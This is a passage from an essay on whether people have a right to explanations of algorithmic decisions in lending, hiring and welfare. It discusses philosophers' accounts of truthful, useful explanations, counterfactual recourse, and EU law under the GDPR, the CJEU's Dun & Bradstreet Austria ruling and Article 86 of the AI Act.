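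The second step of the argument is the most open to challenge, because evidence of unfairness might protect people as well as an explanation would. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest rating, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint even though no employer had explained anything to Behm.

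Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position don't have a lawyer for a father. Someone who learns that an employer rejected them over their credit score probably won't know that the employer was using it as a measure of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful measure. They need to be told this reasoning before they can challenge it.

This is a good reply, but it could equally support giving people lawyers. Vredenburgh wants institutions to provide free experts and advocates, much as welfare offices assign caseworkers. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people who got a notice for "failure to cooperate" no longer had anyone to call to find out which document was missing. If a person has a good caseworker, it may be enough for the caseworker to understand the rules. The right then protects the person's ability to act, and someone else can supply much of the understanding.

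Free expert help also partly answers the question of cost. Vredenburgh accepts that lenders could not afford to write a detailed, personal explanation for everyone, and asks only for a high-level description of the rules. This is often enough to expose a mistake. To detect welfare overpayments, the Australian government used an algorithm that spread people's yearly income evenly across the year. If someone earned $26,000 in six months of seasonal work and claimed benefits for the other six, the algorithm would count $1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those in which they earned nothing, and they might receive a debt notice. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could show that their notices were wrong without a separate explanation of each one.

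How much an institution has to explain also depends on what it is distributing. Vredenburgh argues that when the stakes are high and people face harm or the loss of something they are entitled to, institutions may not use a procedure so opaque that people cannot find out how to comply. Institutions have more latitude with benefits such as jobs, where it is enough that applicants are equally well placed. US law is similar. Lenders must give the "principal reasons" for every adverse credit decision, while employers have to justify their hiring only when there are signs of discrimination. Under official guidance, one such sign is that women are hired at below 80% of the rate for men. If an employer hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 35 of 100 female applicants, the women's rate is 70% of the men's.

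*No right to an explanation* disputes this conclusion, arguing that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no such right. This includes explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions. Even Vredenburgh concedes that explanations are of little use without an appeals process. Sometimes it would also be better to give people more routes to a loan or a job, so that less depends on any one set of rules.

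### How true a justification has to be

According to Fleisher, justifying a decision to the person it affects requires giving true reasons that the person is in a position to understand. If a lender tells an applicant that a low income made default too likely, income must really have driven the decision. Otherwise the lender has failed to respect the applicant's right to an explanation, however sensible the reason sounds.

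This puts a limit on the proposal to relax factivity. Páez holds that a surrogate model only needs to be "true enough" of the original, and that may be right for predicting what a lender will do. The lender that relies on postcodes but cites income gives applicants a surrogate that predicts most of its decisions. But the surrogate fails as a justification, because the lender did not base those decisions on income. Low income may be a good reason to refuse a loan, but an applicant who accepts it as this lender's reason will not think of objecting to the use of postcodes.

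Some inaccuracy is still harmless. LIME's line for the refused applicant is wrong about people whose income and history both differ from the applicant's, but it correctly identifies the two factors that counted against the applicant. A justification can be rough about how much each factor mattered, but it must not name a factor that played no part or leave out one that decided the case.

Vredenburgh's position is less stable. Vredenburgh holds that explanations have to be true because false ones are useless or harmful to people trying to advocate for themselves, yet also allows an institution to decide with a complex model and explain itself with a simpler one that is only approximately right. Vredenburgh describes such explanations as possible and cheap. They are cheap to produce, but the institution would have to check whether they are accurate for the people most likely to complain, such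 as those who narrowly missed the pass mark. Overall fidelity can be high even when the simpler model performs poorly in those cases.

### Advice about getting a different answer

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell designed counterfactual explanations for the people a model decides about. They wanted explanations to help people understand, contest and change a decision, and so to act "rather than merely understand". A statement such as "With five years of history, you would have got the loan" is short, requires no knowledge of machine learning and lets the lender keep its formula secret.

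Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object that a counterfactual describes different inputs, while a person needs to know what to do. They add that actions have side effects. In their example, a lender adds a person's salary to five times their bank balance and requires a total of $225,000. Someone with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

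Suppose that people in this situation save 30% of any increase in salary. A raise to $85,000 would add $3,000 to the balance, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 is exactly $225,000. A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough, although the counterfactual gave $25,000. Both figures are correct about the model, but $25,000 is bad advice because it ignores how salary affects savings, which nobody can learn from the model alone.

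The objection shows that advice needs causal knowledge, but a lender seldom has a reliable causal model of its applicants' lives. The 30% savings rate is an assumption, and someone with a sick parent may save nothing. The lender could instead give the counterfactual, explain that the other inputs may change too, and let applicants account for their own circumstances. Advice also has to hold in the future. If the lender retrains its model next year, five years of history would still have been enough under the old model, but that won't help an applicant who waited.

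Sullivan and Kasirzadeh raise a different worry in *Explanation Hacking* (2024). Many true counterfactuals are available for any decision, and the institution chooses which of them people hear. The refused applicant had three routes to a loan: a longer credit history, more income, or some of each. A lender that sells credit cards might mention only the credit history and suggest one of its cards to build it. Another might steer people it doesn't want as customers towards the slowest route. Both lenders' statements would be true, so a regulator who checked them against the model would find no fault.

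They conclude, with good reason, that explanations should aim at understanding rather than recourse, the opposite of what Wachter and colleagues recommended. An applicant who understood that the lender multiplies income by history could work out all three routes and choose among them without relying on the lender's selection.

But few real models are so easy to understand, and an applicant may reasonably prefer a usable suggestion to a lesson. Lenders could also reduce the problem by letting applicants choose which changes to enter and see the results. Applicants could then explore the routes open to them, gaining both advice and some functional understanding. This would also make the rules easier to game, so a lender that relies on something like the number of bank accounts would have a reason to resist.

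### Explaining the institution

An explanation can concern the organisation that uses a model instead of the model itself. Theunissen and Browning (2022) propose this for medicine in *Putting Explainable AI in Context*. They think doctors need to know why they should rely on a system in their own practice, and that neither explanations of single outputs nor accuracy figures show this. An *institutional explanation* sets out the assumptions built into the system, how its makers measured accuracy, how they expect staff to use it, and who audits it for bias and failure.

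In an equivalent, the lender might state that it tested the score on applicants from the same region, that an outside auditor compares approval rates every year, and that an officer reviews anyone within one point of the pass mark. A person can check most of this without access to the model, and it could reveal problems that no explanation of a single decision would show. For example, a customer might learn that the lender had never tested its score on recent immigrants.

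Theunissen and Browning, however, write about professionals who use a system, and the person it decides about has other questions. A refused applicant can't tell from everything the lender has published about its audits whether income or credit history was the problem. The institutional account comes closest to a justification, since it gives reasons for trusting the procedure. To contest a particular decision, a person also needs at least a statement of the main factors behind it.

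### Whether machines face a higher standard than people

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues review evidence that people often cannot accurately explain how they reached a decision. They worry that regulators demand more of algorithms than any human could provide. People justify what they do by citing beliefs, aims and reasons. Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms should meet the same standard, so they prefer explanations in terms of reasons to accounts of a system's internal structure.

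Günther and Kasirzadeh reply in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022) that a double standard is sometimes right. They describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people, and explain what this means for areas such as automated transport.

The case for a higher standard for models seems strong in lending. A flaw in a model affects every applicant in the same way, whereas one officer's prejudice affects only the people that officer sees. An officer can also respond to questions and change their mind, while a model will give the same refusal each time. Testing a model is also cheaper. An auditor can change an applicant's sex on the form and run the model again, but an officer asked to decide the same case twice would remember the first decision. Vredenburgh makes a similar point about cost and concludes that requirements for algorithms should be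 at least as strict as those for people.

None of this shows that algorithms need to be transparent down to their weights. Zerilli and colleagues are right that a person contesting a refusal needs reasons, which a description of the network's layers would not supply. But algorithms should have to meet a higher standard of evidence than human officers that the stated reasons are the real ones, because people can test a model but usually have to trust an officer's account.

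### What European law requires

EU law also applies a double standard to human and automated decisions. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect them significantly. The rule does not require a loan officer who refuses an applicant on instinct to provide any information. It can cover credit scores even when another company makes the final decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that producing a score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it.

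In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU explained what "meaningful information" is. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score indicating that her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

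An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm assigned her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert thought she should also get a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the firm was telling the truth.

The Court of Justice instead held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this, and a company cannot avoid explaining on the grounds that its system is complex. The Austrian court could find that telling CK how far different data would have led to a different result was sufficiently transparent and intelligible.

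The judgment contains all three requirements that philosophers have tried to separate. The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be true. The lender that blames income when it used postcodes would be in breach, even if most applicants could predict its decisions from what it told them. The Court also held that Dun & Bradstreet had to account for any difference between the score it sent CK and the profile behind the refusal. The explanation must be intelligible because people who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot make full use of their right to challenge it. It must also be useful, since the Court said the "main purpose" of the right to an explanation is to enable people to express their view and contest the decision.

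The Court requires only a modest understanding. A company must describe its procedure so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Nobody has to test whether the person understood, so a company could comply by sending a clear letter that most of its customers misread. A lender's formula might be an acceptable explanation if it were as simple as income times history, since the Court objected to complex formulas.

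The Court's remark about different data leading to different results is harder to reconcile with the rest. "With five years of history, you would have got the loan" is true and easy to follow, but it leaves out income and so describes only part of the procedure. A company that chose its counterfactuals in the way Sullivan and Kasirzadeh fear could try to rely on this remark. The better reading is that a company may present the information as counterfactuals but must still reveal what it actually did.

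CK did not win a general right to check the explanation herself. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that normally allowed such requests to be refused to protect trade secrets. Someone in CK's position therefore relies partly on an official who has seen more of the information than she has to ensure that the explanation is true.

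The judgment does not oblige a company to justify its criteria. The Court referred to the reasons that led to a decision, which may be bad reasons. CK could learn that her address had lowered her score without being told why an address should count in judging whether she can pay €10 a month. She would have to raise that question herself when contesting the decision, which is the difficulty Vredenburgh's normative explanations are meant to remove.

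### The AI Act's right to explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right. According to the text in RGPD's *Article 86*, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that certain high-risk AI systems played in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation takes the decision "on the basis of the output" of such a system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person thinks it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

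Explaining what part the system played is something like giving an institutional explanation. A lender would have to tell an applicant whether the score decided the outcome or an officer weighed it against other factors. This suits the cases that Article 86 adds, because a human may have made the final decision in them. The article applies only to high-risk systems, and only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, expects it to have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR.

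Article 86 has no equivalent of "actually applied". A court would probably agree that a false explanation is not a meaningful one, but the article does not state this explicitly. It doesn't mention contesting decisions either. That purpose appears in the preamble, where *Recital 171* (Mishcon de Reya) states that people should be able to rely on the explanation when they exercise their rights. The European consumer organisation BEUC insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that what people learn under Article 86 must enable them to challenge decisions effectively.

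It is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amended timetable reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not list that chapter as postponed. On paper, the right has therefore applied since 2 August 2026.

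Two other provisions weaken an applicant's claim to an explanation under Article 86. The rule that classifies credit scoring as high-risk is among those postponed to December 2027. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before that date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. A lender could therefore argue that it owes no such explanation for a model it uses today, and perhaps none later if it does not significantly change the model's design. An applicant refused by a fully automated system would do better to rely on the GDPR.

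Article 14, one of the postponed rules, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people supervising a system can, as far as is appropriate, understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring understanding in the sense of an ability, because the requirement concerns what a particular person can do, which depends on their role.

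Supervisors must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. As the apartment experiments showed, seeing how a model works may not protect them from it. A lender preparing for December 2027 could test its officers by giving them some clearly wrong refusals and counting how many they overturn.
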